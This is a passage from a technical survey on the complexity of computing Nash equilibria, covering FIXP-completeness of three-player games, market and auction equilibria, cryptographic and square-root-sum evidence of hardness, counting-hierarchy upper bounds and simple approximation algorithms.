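As in the repeated-squaring game, the number of players is fixed at ten, however many gates the circuit has. Each of the three main players holds all the circuit's values, and one mediator and one checker serve every gate. A main player has a block of two actions, yes and no, for each of the N gates.

Multiplication needs three main players. A player chooses only one action at a time, so the same player can never choose yes for two different gates at once. The multiplication gate therefore takes one input from the second main player and the other from the third, while the first holds the result. Copying gates, which use f(x) = x − v to reproduce a value v, then pass the result to the other two players.

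Each of these five main players has one of the other five as a partner, who names a block. If the player has chosen an action in that block, the player wins a large bonus and the partner loses the same amount. In equilibrium, each main player must therefore give every block a total probability of exactly 1/N. If some blocks were more likely than others, the partner would never name the most likely ones. The player would then have no chance of a bonus there and would stop using them, which contradicts their being the most likely.

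This requirement is stricter than in the PPAD proof, where the representatives spread their probability almost evenly and we recover a value by dividing by the total for its block. An SL-reduction doesn't allow that division, because each coordinate of the answer must be a linear function of a single probability. When the blocks are exactly equal, the yes corresponding to a value v has probability v/N, so we recover v by multiplying by N. The payoffs must also account for this scaling. For example, the inputs 0.6 and 0.5 now have probabilities 0.6/N and 0.5/N, so the output player's possible loss in the multiplication gate rises from 1 to N².

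### Feeding the output back

So far the circuit has free inputs. To remove them, Etessami and Yannakakis replace each input variable with the output that should equal it. For F(x) = 1 − x², this leaves three gates:

q<sub>1</sub> = 1, q<sub>2</sub> = q<sub>3</sub> · q<sub>3</sub>, and q<sub>3</sub> = q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>.

In equilibrium all three equations hold at once, so q<sub>3</sub> = 1 − q<sub>3</sub>² and q<sub>3</sub> must be about 0.618. Applying F repeatedly from 0.6 does not lead to this value. It gives 0.64, then 0.590, then 0.651, each further from the fixed point than the last.

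Every equilibrium of the ten-player game gives a fixed point of the original circuit, and every fixed point extends to an equilibrium. However, several equilibria may represent the same fixed point. For example, if a gate's value is zero, the mediator always says no in that gate, and the checker may say no with any probability of at least 1/2.

### From ten players to three

The last step again uses Bubelis's transformation. The first player of the new three-player game has all the actions of the ten old players and plays each with a tenth of its old probability. Multiplying these probabilities by ten turns every equilibrium of the new game into an equilibrium of the old one, and every equilibrium of the old game arises this way.

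Each coordinate of the fixed point is therefore exactly 10N times one of the first player's probabilities. In the example N = 3, so the action for "yes" in the third gate has probability 0.618/30 ≈ 0.0206, and multiplying by 30 recovers the fixed point. Since every problem in FIXP reduces to finding a fixed point of a circuit, this proves that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-hard. The problem is also in FIXP, by Nash's function, so it is FIXP-complete.

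The same reduction shows that the decision and approximation versions are complete for FIXP<sub>d</sub> and FIXP<sub>a</sub>. For FIXP<sub>pc</sub>, which asks for binary digits, multiplying by 30 would change the sequence of digits. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore add unused gates until N is a power of two, and add six players with one action each to bring the total to sixteen. The multiplier is then a power of two, so multiplying by it only shifts the digits.

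Completeness also implies that shallow formulas capture all of FIXP. Any circuit can be turned into a game, and the game into Nash's function, which is a short formula with only a few layers of operations if a single addition may have many terms. The equilibrium conditions take the place of the circuit's depth, with one set of conditions for each gate.

Etessami and Yannakakis suggest that the result explains why the proofs of Nash's theorem differ with the number of players. The Lemke–Howson path gives a direct proof for two players, whereas the proofs for three or more rely on a fixed-point theorem.

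### Why the third player matters

An action's expected payoff is linear in the strategy of a single opponent, but contains products of probabilities when there are two independent opponents. The multiplication gate needs such products, and Bubelis's transformation represents the longer products in the ten-player game using only products of two probabilities.

In a two-player game, by contrast, the function that avoids division is piecewise linear, so its fixed points are no harder to find than those of piecewise-linear circuits. The example 1 − x² shows that no SL-reduction can turn every algebraic circuit into a two-player game. Every two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational equilibrium. An SL-reduction would multiply one of that equilibrium's probabilities by a rational number and add another rational number, giving a rational fixed point of 1 − x², but the only fixed point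 is irrational. This argument applies only to exact solutions. It is not known whether approximating fixed points in FIXP is harder than PPAD.

Having many players does not by itself make the problem hard. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The expected payoff of an action is therefore linear in the other players' strategies. Etessami and Yannakakis show that the division-free function is again piecewise linear, so an exact rational equilibrium exists and finding one is in PPAD.

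### Why the gates must be exact

In an exact equilibrium, every gate equation holds without error. If we knew only that the regrets were small, each gate could be slightly wrong, and the prepared circuit would magnify these errors in several ways.

Squaring a number roughly doubles its relative error. After twenty squarings, a value that was initially off by one part in a million is off by a factor of almost three. Max and min can also amplify errors, because the circuit computes them using √((a − b)²). When a and b are equal, an error of 10<sup>−6</sup> under the root produces an error of 10<sup>−3</sup> in the root.

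Scaling causes the most trouble. With d = 5, the factor t is 2<sup>−32</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. If a gate is accurate only to 10<sup>−6</sup>, t is indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by t would turn that error into more than 4,000. The errors would therefore have to be smaller than t.

The PPAD proof avoids this problem because it uses only piecewise-linear gates and concerns approximate fixed points. As Shimizu explains, a hardness proof for approximate solutions can replace a curved function with straight pieces if the error stays within the allowed bound. A proof for exact solutions has to enforce the curved function itself.

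A near-exact equilibrium also contains errors, but they don't pass through the gates, because it lies close to an exact equilibrium in which every gate works perfectly. The errors are only multiplied by 10N when we read off the answer. With a thousand gates the multiplier is 10,000, so we need four more decimal digits in the equilibrium than we want in the fixed point. A method that found near-exact equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits would therefore do the same for the fixed points of all algebraic circuits. The theorem doesn't cover ε-equilibria, which may be far from every exact equilibrium.

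### Stricter kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists often want to exclude implausible Nash equilibria, such as those that depend on a threat nobody would carry out. In Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, players must allow for others' mistakes. Formally, it is a limit, as ε goes to zero, of strategy profiles in which every action has positive probability and any action that is not a best response has probability at most ε.

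Such refinements inherit the hardness because a profile close to a perfect equilibrium is also close to a Nash equilibrium, so a method for finding the first also finds the second. It is more difficult to prove that the stricter problem is no harder. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, does this for games played as a sequence of moves, in which players may not see everything but remember their own past moves and what they knew. In these games, computing a profile close to a perfect, quasi-perfect or sequential equilibrium is FIXP<sub>a</sub>-complete. Etessami and three co-authors had already proved the same for perfect equilibria of normal-form games.

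The membership proof uses a circuit whose fixed points are equilibria with mistakes of size ε. A small circuit can make ε extremely small by repeated squaring, the same device that made small regret unreliable. This helps to approximate a limit but does not produce the limit itself, and Etessami does not show that finding an exact perfect equilibrium is in FIXP. Perfect equilibria are also hard to recognise. Deciding whether a given profile in a three-player normal-form game is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, whereas checking whether it is a Nash equilibrium is easy.

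Quasi-proper equilibrium is stricter still, because it requires a mistake that lowers a player's payoff more to be much less likely than one that lowers it less. Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, prove that finding a near-exact one is FIXP<sub>a</sub>-complete with three or more players. For two players, they prove PPAD-completeness when the strategies are written as expressions in an infinitely small ε. Adding a third player therefore has the same effect as it does for Nash equilibrium. They also leave open whether the exact problem is in FIXP.

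*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proves that finding one exact, ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game with sequential moves is FIXP-complete. The payoff table of such a game can be exponentially larger than the game itself, so this result does not follow from writing out the table and applying Nash's function.

### Markets

Market prices are in equilibrium if no commodity's demand exceeds its supply and demand equals supply for every commodity with a positive price. Let g<sub>i</sub>(p) be demand minus supply for commodity i at prices p, where the prices are non-negative and sum to 1. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding exact equilibrium prices is FIXP-complete when algebraic circuits or formulas specify the functions g<sub>i</sub>.

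The hardness proof uses a formula by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa. Take a continuous function f from the set of price vectors to itself, and define

g(p) = f(p) − c·p, where c = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>(p) / Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>².

The choice of c makes the total value of g(p) at prices p zero, as it must be when people spend exactly what they earn. At equilibrium prices, f<sub>i</sub>(p) = c·p<sub>i</sub> for every commodity with a positive price. If p<sub>i</sub> is zero, then f<sub>i</sub>(p) cannot be positive, so it is zero too. Hence f(p) = c·p, and since the coordinates of f(p) and of p both sum to 1, c = 1 and p is a fixed point of f.

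The result applies to markets described directly by demand functions, which can be chosen freely in the proof, so it does not show that every standard model of consumers is equally hard. According to Shimizu, FIXP-hardness is still open for exchange markets with constant-elasticity-of-substitution utilities, a common family in economics.

In the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, the participants' preferences have to produce the nonlinear equations. Shimizu lists this case as open too, but Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, prove that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, even if we need only the allocation and not the prices. They start from a three-player game, express its equilibrium conditions as quadratic equations, and rewrite those using reciprocals. Participants with fixed budgets then enforce the reciprocals through their spending.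 An earlier proof that finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-hard used linear approximations of demand, which Liu and colleagues could not reuse because their equations have to hold exactly.

### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Online advertisers often let software control their bids across many such auctions. Under throttling, each advertiser has fixed bids and a budget, and the software chooses the probability that the advertiser takes part. In equilibrium, no advertiser's expected spending exceeds its budget, and any advertiser with money left over always takes part.

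A small case shows how irrational numbers arise. Two advertisers each have a budget of 1. Each bids 2 for one item on which the other bids 1, and 2 for a further item on which an outsider, who always takes part, bids 1. If the first advertiser takes part, the expected payment is 1 for the item contested by the outsider and θ<sub>2</sub> for the item contested by the second advertiser, where θ<sub>2</sub> is that advertiser's probability of taking part. (On the item where the first advertiser bids only 1, winning means that the other is absent, so the price is zero.) Always taking part would cost more than the budget, so in equilibrium

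θ<sub>1</sub>(1 + θ<sub>2</sub>) = 1 and θ<sub>2</sub>(1 + θ<sub>1</sub>) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ<sub>1</sub> = θ<sub>2</sub>. The common value satisfies θ² + θ = 1, so it is again 0.618, the fixed point of 1 − x². Each equation also has the form θ<sub>1</sub> = 1/(1 + θ<sub>2</sub>), which is one of the reciprocal gates in Shimizu's circuits.

Two papers from November 2026 independently extend such relations to complete hardness proofs. Shimizu proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three models:

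- throttling with budgets;
- pacing with a return-on-investment constraint, where the software multiplies all of an advertiser's values by the same number to obtain bids, and total payments must not exceed the total value won;
- sponsored shopping with budgets, where sellers bid for ranked positions and may own several products.

Huang and colleagues prove the same for all three, and also for sponsored shopping with a return-on-investment constraint, which Shimizu describes as open. Their circuits use the product (1 + x)(1 + y)/4 instead of reciprocals. They show that finding near-exact multipliers or participation probabilities is FIXP<sub>a</sub>-complete in each model. For throttling, the hardness holds even with at most four items per bidder and three positive bids per item.

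Shimizu points out that the auction rule cannot supply the multiplication. The second-highest bid is the largest of the pairwise minimums, so it is a piecewise-linear function of the bids. The curved relations come from the financial constraints, here return-on-investment targets. When pacing has to respect a fixed budget instead, an exact rational equilibrium always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete.

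### Three-player zero-sum games

Adding a player with one action turns any three-player game into a four-player zero-sum game with the same equilibria, so finding an exact equilibrium of a four-player zero-sum game is FIXP-hard. Applying the same construction to two-player games shows only that the three-player zero-sum problem is PPAD-hard. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, noted that this problem lies in FIXP but that its precise complexity appeared to be unknown. More recent work has narrowed the question, but it remains open.

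*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) constructs a three-player game whose only equilibrium is irrational. Two of the players have identical payoffs, and their opponent has the opposite payoff. Doubling the opponent's payoffs makes all three sum to zero and leaves the equilibrium unchanged. The exact three-player zero-sum problem therefore has no SL-reduction to the two-player problem. But an irrational solution is not enough to prove FIXP-hardness, which requires a way to encode every algebraic circuit.

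The other recent results concern approximate equilibria and do not determine how hard exact ones are. The same 2025 paper proves that finding an ε-equilibrium with two players against one is complete for CLS, the class of PPAD problems that can also be solved by local search. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem becomes PPAD-complete with two players on each side.

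Berthelsen and Hansen showed that three-player zero-sum games can represent systems of polynomial equations. In their construction, the first player picks an equation and a sign, while the other two pick variables, and the probabilities of their picks serve as a proposed solution. If the proposal violates an equation, the first player can profit by picking that equation with the right sign. An equilibrium in which everyone's payoff is zero therefore exists exactly when the system has a solution. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is hard for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This does not imply that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is equally hard, because a solver might return one in which the first player's payoff is positive. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the equations have no solution,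 and may exist even when they have one.

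## How strong the evidence of hardness is

Nobody has proved that any problem in PPAD or FIXP cannot be solved in polynomial time, and such a proof would settle larger open questions. Solutions to PPAD problems are quick to check, so if P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Proving that two-player equilibria cannot be computed in polynomial time would therefore prove that P and NP differ. Without such a proof, researchers can still rule out particular kinds of algorithm and show which other problems a fast algorithm for equilibria would solve.

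### Algorithms that only use function values

Scarf's method evaluates a Brouwer function at chosen points and uses no other information about it. An exponential lower bound is easy to prove for such algorithms. In End-of-Line, suppose a deterministic algorithm can call S and P on any string but cannot look inside the circuits. We can make up the answers as we go. When the algorithm queries the current tip of the line, we name a fresh string as its successor. When it queries any other new string, we declare that string isolated. Each query uses up at most one fresh string, so we need not reveal an end until the algorithm has queried all but one of the 2<sup>n</sup> strings. For n = 100, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> queries.

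Etessami and Yannakakis cite similar results for continuous functions. Finding a point that the function barely moves can take exponentially many evaluations, and no finite number of evaluations is enough in general to find a point close to an exact fixed point.

But an algorithm that is given a game can read the payoffs that define its Nash function. Two-player zero-sum games have Nash functions too, yet linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time by working with the payoff table. Etessami and Yannakakis likewise point out that near-exact equilibria can always be computed in exponential time, although the query results alone would suggest that this is impossible. The lower bounds show that a fast algorithm has to use the description of the game, as linear programming does for zero-sum games.

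### Hard instances from cryptography

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on randomly generated instances, and some of these problems can be turned into End-of-Line. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen (2015) do this in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium*. Their line runs through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a very large T, and each number has a signature that only the holder of a secret key can compute. A public circuit checks the signature on i and returns i + 1 with its own signature. The signature on T marks the end of the line, and the circuit provides no shortcut to it. Since the circuit contains the key, it has to be obfuscated, which means rewriting it so that it still works but hides the key. End-of-Line also needs a circuit that steps backwards, which the construction obtains by storing a few earlier vertices along with the current one.

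The proof assumes a strong form of obfuscation and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE* (Jawale, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) relies on a more standard assumption instead. The vertices of its graph are snapshots of a long calculation, each with a short proof that the snapshot is correct. A false snapshot with an acceptable proof could create an extra end in the graph, but the assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can find such a snapshot.

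In the learning with errors (LWE) problem, someone picks a secret vector of n whole numbers modulo q and publishes many random linear equations that the vector almost satisfies. With q = 97 and the secret (3, 10), for example, 5s<sub>1</sub> + 20s<sub>2</sub> equals 21 modulo 97, but the published equation might say 22. Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from exact equations, but it fails here because it repeatedly adds equations together, and their errors accumulate until they hide the answer.

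Different applications require different assumptions about how hard LWE is, and *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) distinguishes exponential, sub-exponential and quasi-polynomial versions. Jawale and colleagues need the sub-exponential version, under which, for some constant β between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves the problem in time 2<sup>n<sup>β</sup></sup>. If β were 1/2, an instance with n = 10,000 would take about 2<sup>100</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>10,000</sup> for a fully exponential problem.

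The assumption had not been refuted as of early December 2026, although two results from November bear on it. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes it as consistent with the best known algorithms. LWE is at least as hard as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The fastest known method for that takes exponential time.

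- An internal Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, encryption standards that rest on a variant of LWE with extra algebraic structure. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three companion papers support the security of lattice cryptography. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) adds that as of 5 December there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use.
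- Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an algorithm for some structured variants from the recent refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. In the simplest case, its running time is 2 to a power of about n/√(log n). That contradicts fully exponential hardness for these variants. But n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n<sup>β</sup> for every β below 1, so the sub-exponential assumption survives.

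New hardness proofs continue to build on it, such as *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026).

A fast algorithm for two-player equilibria would break LWE, but breaking LWE would only remove this piece of evidence that finding equilibria is hard. The hard games come from putting cryptographic circuits through the PPAD reduction, so we can infer little from them about the games that economists usually write down.

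### Comparing square roots

The evidence that PPAD is hard also applies to computing near-exact equilibria in three-player games, since a sufficiently accurate near-exact equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium. Two problems about comparing numbers provide further evidence that near-exact equilibria are even harder to compute.

SQRT-SUM asks whether √d<sub>1</sub> + … + √d<sub>n</sub> ≤ k for given positive integers. For example, is √2 + √1128 at most 35? The sum is 35.000 to three decimals, but it is about 34.99992 to five, so the answer is yes. The problem arises whenever we compare total lengths, because the distance between two points with integer coordinates is the square root of an integer. This is why nobody has been able to place the travelling salesman problem for points in the plane in NP, since we may be unable to tell quickly whether a proposed tour is short enough.

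Exact ties cause no difficulty because the sum can equal an integer only if every d<sub>i</sub> is a perfect square, which is easy to test (Elder 2026, *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*). If there is no tie, we can compute more digits until the sum is clearly above or below k, but nobody knows how many digits this may take.

The usual lower bound on a nonzero difference comes from multiplying together all the numbers we get by changing the signs of the roots. This product is always an integer, so if it is not zero, each factor is at least 1 divided by the product of the others, in absolute value. In the example, the four numbers 35 ± √2 ± √1128 have product 1. Three of them multiply to about 13,300, so the fourth, 35 − √2 − √1128, is about 1/13,300. But n roots can produce 2<sup>n</sup> factors, so the bound does not rule out a difference that only shows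 up after exponentially many digits.

Elder notes that SQRT-SUM would be in P if polynomially many digits were guaranteed to be enough to decide the comparison. The near ties constructed so far are not nearly as close as the worst case allowed. Elder cites sums of n roots of integers up to N that come within about N<sup>−c·n<sup>1/3</sup></sup> of an integer, for a constant c, and detecting such a difference takes only about n<sup>1/3</sup> log N digits. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) report in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that many researchers expect SQRT-SUM to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

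None had appeared by late November 2026, although the problem dates from 1976. That month OpenAI published a linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the size of the coefficients. Elder explains that this does not settle SQRT-SUM either, because a linear constraint requiring x to be at least √d would need √d itself as a coefficient.

### The sign of a huge integer

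PosSLP asks whether the integer computed by a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, is positive. One such sequence is

1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 2 · 2 = 4, 4 · 2 = 8, 3 · 3 = 9, 8 − 9 = −1,

for which the answer is no. Forty more steps, each squaring the last number, could turn 8 into an integer with more than three trillion binary digits. In general a program may add and subtract many such numbers, and writing out the result would take far too long.

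Testing whether the result is zero is much easier. We can run the program modulo a randomly chosen prime, which keeps the numbers small. A non-zero remainder proves that the result is not zero, and if we choose the prime from a suitable range, a non-zero result is likely to leave a non-zero remainder. But we cannot tell the sign from the remainder, since 8 and −1 both leave remainder 2 when divided by 3.

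SQRT-SUM is no harder than PosSLP, so a fast algorithm for PosSLP would also give one for SQRT-SUM. Etessami and Yannakakis describe an idealised computer that adds, multiplies and divides rational numbers exactly in one step each, however long the numbers are. It can solve SQRT-SUM in polynomial time. Allender, Bürgisser and two co-authors proved that an ordinary computer with a subroutine for PosSLP can solve, also in polynomial time, every yes-or-no problem that the idealised computer can solve in polynomial time.

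*PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) notes that nobody has proved PosSLP hard unconditionally. *On the Hardness of PosSLP* (2023) gives evidence of hardness that depends on a conjecture about the radicals of polynomials. The radical of a polynomial keeps one copy of each factor, so the radical of (x − 1)<sup>8</sup>(x + 2) is (x − 1)(x + 2). The conjecture is that if a short program computes a polynomial in one variable, a short program also computes its radical. If this is true, a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

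### Never or almost always

Etessami and Yannakakis reduce SQRT-SUM and PosSLP to three-player games. For any fixed ε > 0, such as 0.01, each instance becomes a game with a single equilibrium, in which one particular action has probability either 0 or at least 1 − ε. Knowing which case holds gives the answer to the original instance.

The games reuse the player who guesses which of two actions an opponent will use. Gates for arithmetic and square roots make the probabilities of those two actions proportional to the numbers being compared, so a tiny difference between the numbers determines whether an action is played never or almost always. A tie would leave the guesser indifferent, but ties are avoidable. In PosSLP, for instance, we can replace the integer N with 2N − 1, which is positive exactly when N is and is never zero.

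In these games, even a rough approximation of an exact equilibrium is hard to compute, so the hardness does not come only from the infinitely many digits of irrational numbers. Suppose that ε = 0.01 and that an algorithm could find the probability of the action to within 0.49. It would return at most 0.49 if the true probability is 0, and at least 0.50 otherwise, so its answer would solve the original problem. The same argument works for any fixed error below 1/2, so achieving such an error is at least as hard as PosSLP. An error of exactly 1/2 is trivial to achieve, because the answer 0.5 is within 1/2 of every probability.

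The demand that does the work is closeness to an exact equilibrium. A profile with the wrong guess can still have a tiny regret.

If near-exact equilibria had short, quickly checkable certificates, SQRT-SUM and PosSLP would both be in NP. Etessami and Yannakakis warn that confusing ε-equilibria with near-exact ones would lead to this unproved conclusion. The lack of such certificates also means that Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument against NP-hardness does not apply here. If the conjecture about radicals holds, a polynomial-time algorithm for near-exact equilibria would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.

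Knowing the supports removes the difficulty in two-player games, but not in games with three or more players. Etessami and Yannakakis show that even when a game has a single equilibrium, and every player uses every action in it, deciding whether a particular action has probability below ε or above 1 − ε is SQRT-SUM-hard and PosSLP-hard.

They also prove that it is #P-hard to compute a chosen binary digit of an equilibrium probability if the digit's position is given in binary. #P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. A small multiplication shows how a count can end up in the digits of a number. To count the subsets of {1, 2, 3} with each possible sum, we multiply 1 + X, 1 + X<sup>2</sup> and 1 + X<sup>3</sup>. For X = 1000 the product is

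1,001,001,002,001,001,001.

The block "002" is at the position of X<sup>3</sup> because two subsets, {3} and {1, 2}, sum to 3. With larger weights, repeated squaring still computes the product in a few steps, but the block we want may be exponentially many digits along. This result matters little for approximation, since nobody would ask for a probability to that many digits.

### The upper bounds improve

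The natural upper bound for near-exact equilibria is ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, because equations can force variables to be 0 or 1, like the truth values in a SAT formula. John Canny proved in 1988 that PSPACE contains ∃ℝ. Schaefer and Štefankovič, in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals*, show that the class stays the same if the systems contain only strict inequalities. If such a system has a solution, it also has a rational one, because the inequalities still hold when we move the solution slightly to a rational point, so the hardness of ∃ℝ doesn't come from irrational solutions.

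PSPACE remained the best upper bound on ∃ℝ for 38 years. Whether ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a part of PSPACE, was still an open question in June 2026, according to *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent*.

The hierarchy starts from PP, the class of problems for which some randomised polynomial-time machine accepts with probability above 1/2 if the answer is yes and at most 1/2 if it is no. This is a weak requirement because the gap between the two probabilities can be tiny. A typical problem in PP is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. The second level of the hierarchy consists of the problems such a machine can solve if it can also look up answers to a PP problem at any step. At the third level, it can look up answers to a second-level problem, and so on.

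Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊂ CH*, used ChatGPT to prove that ∃ℝ lies in the fourth level. That manuscript dates from 29 September. A separate proof by OpenAI, dated 4 October, places ∃ℝ in the twenty-sixth level. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it among the results of an unreleased OpenAI model. Meiburg's basic argument, before the refinements that reach the fourth level, goes as follows:

1. Move every term to one side of its equation, square each side and add up the squares. The sum F is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when the equations have a real solution. If they have none, F always stays above some tiny positive number that we can calculate.
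2. Add very small sixth powers of the variables to F. The new function has only finitely many critical points, where all its slopes vanish, and a real solution exists exactly when F is below a known threshold at one of the real critical points.
3. Construct a test polynomial that is negative at the real critical points we want and positive at the other real ones, and multiply its values at all the critical points, including complex ones. Complex points come in mirror-image pairs, which contribute factors of the form (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b². The product is therefore negative exactly when an odd number of critical points qualify.
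4. To rule out an even number, guess a short list of extra conditions that leaves only one qualifying point.

A problem with n variables can have up to 5<sup>n</sup> critical points, so the numbers involved have exponentially many digits. A polynomial-time machine cannot write them down, but computing a chosen digit or the sign is in the counting hierarchy.

Meiburg's methods also improve the bounds for the two comparison problems. Both were known to be in the third level of the hierarchy, and are now known to be in BPP<sup>PP</sup>, which lies inside the second level. BPP<sup>PP</sup> is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a small chance of error, given an oracle for PP problems.

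| Problem | Best bound before autumn 2026 | Bound since then |
|---|---|---|
| ∃ℝ | PSPACE | fourth level of the counting hierarchy |
| Near-exact equilibria | PSPACE | counting hierarchy |
| PosSLP and SQRT-SUM | third level of the counting hierarchy | BPP<sup>PP</sup>, inside the second level |

*Convexity is overrated* (Pak, 2026) applies the new bound to measuring shortest paths on the surface of a four-dimensional polytope, which places that problem in the second level as well. But the second level is still far above NP, and neither PosSLP nor SQRT-SUM is known to be in NP, let alone P.

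### Finding an equilibrium by halving boxes

The bound for near-exact equilibria follows from a simple search. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities in the players' probabilities. We can add an inequality requiring the first probability to be at most 1/2, and deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is a problem in ∃ℝ.

In Orzech and Rinard's three-player game, the first player's only equilibrium probability is about 0.566. The answers to the first four questions are:

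- at most 1/2? No.
- at most 3/4? Yes.
- at most 5/8? Yes.
- at most 9/16? No.

The probability therefore lies between 9/16 and 5/8. Once the interval is short enough, we keep it as a constraint and start on the next probability. Keeping the earlier constraints ensures that all the intervals belong to the same equilibrium. Together, the intervals form a small box that contains an exact equilibrium, and any point in the box approximates that equilibrium after a slight adjustment to make each player's probabilities sum to 1. In a three-player game with ten actions per player, finding all 30 probabilities to 20 binary digits takes 600 questions.

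Because the number of questions is polynomial, computing near-exact equilibria is at most polynomially harder than solving problems in ∃ℝ, so it is also in the counting hierarchy. If P equalled PP, the whole hierarchy would collapse to P, and near-exact equilibria could be computed in polynomial time. The PSPACE bound gave this conclusion only under the stronger assumption that P equals PSPACE. The new bound also makes it unlikely that computing near-exact equilibria is PSPACE-hard.

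The search may do more than necessary. When a game has several equilibria, it always finds one with the smallest possible first probability, to within the chosen accuracy, but FIXP<sub>a</sub> requires only an approximation to any one of them.

### Equilibria with a stated property

Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in a given box is one of many problems that ask whether an equilibrium with a given property exists. Gilboa and Zemel proved several of these problems NP-complete for two players, and Conitzer and Sandholm added more. The equilibrium's supports are a short certificate for a "yes" answer, because the linear program that finds a two-player equilibrium from its supports can include the extra condition.

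With three or more players the same kinds of question become ∃ℝ-complete. Schaefer and Štefankovič gave the first example: does a game have an equilibrium in which no player uses any action with probability above 1/2? They first showed that it is ∃ℝ-hard to decide whether a polynomial map from a ball to itself has a fixed point in a smaller ball inside it, and then used Etessami and Yannakakis's construction to turn the map into a three-player game. According to Berthelsen and Hansen, later work by Garg and co-authors and by Bilò and Mavronicolas extended the result to questions such as these:

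- Is there an equilibrium in which every player gets at least a given payoff, or at most a given payoff?
- Is there one in which every player uses at least, or at most, a given number of actions?
- Is there one whose supports contain given sets of actions, or lie inside them?
- Is there more than one equilibrium?

Berthelsen and Hansen prove that all of these remain ∃ℝ-hard for three-player zero-sum games. For games in which all players have the same role, like the game of A and B, they also prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists in which the players use different strategies is NP-complete with two players and ∃ℝ-complete with three.

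The difference between two players and three is easy to overlook, as work on strong Nash equilibria shows. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their strategies together so that everyone in the group gains. Berthelsen and Hansen prove that deciding whether a game has one is ∃ℝ-complete with three or more players. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm had concluded that the problem is NP-complete, after finding a polynomial-time test of whether a given rational profile is a strong equilibrium. But Berthelsen and Hansen point out that all the strong equilibria of a game may be irrational, and that even rational ones may need exponentially many digits, so a "yes" answer need not have a short certificate.

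## How good an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time

Finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is part of the input, so nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm that makes the regret as small as we like. But some polynomial-time algorithms guarantee a fixed bound on regret in every game. With payoffs between 0 and 1, every profile is a 1-equilibrium, so only guarantees below 1 matter. For two-player games, the best guarantee fell from 3/4 in 2006 to about 0.31 in 2026.

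### One half in three steps

In 2006 Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published a method that is simple enough to carry out by hand:

1. Pick any row i, and find the column player's best response j to it.
2. Find the row player's best response k to j.
3. Let the column player always play j, and let the row player play i and k with probability 1/2 each.

The result is always a 1/2-equilibrium. Half the time the row player plays k, which is a best response to j. The other half they play i, which earns at most 1 less than k, so their regret is at most 1/2. The column player gains nothing by switching from j when the row player plays i, and at most 1 when the row player plays k, so their regret is also at most 1/2.

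In the penalty kick, suppose the goalkeeper starts by diving left. The kicker's best response is to shoot right, and the goalkeeper's best response to that is to dive right. The method therefore has the goalkeeper dive left or right with equal probability while the kicker always shoots right. The goalkeeper earns 1/3 on average but could earn 2/3 by always diving right, so the goalkeeper's regret is 1/3. The kicker would score half the time on either side, so the kicker has no regret.

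The next table, with the row player's payoff first, shows that the method can do as badly as its guarantee allows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

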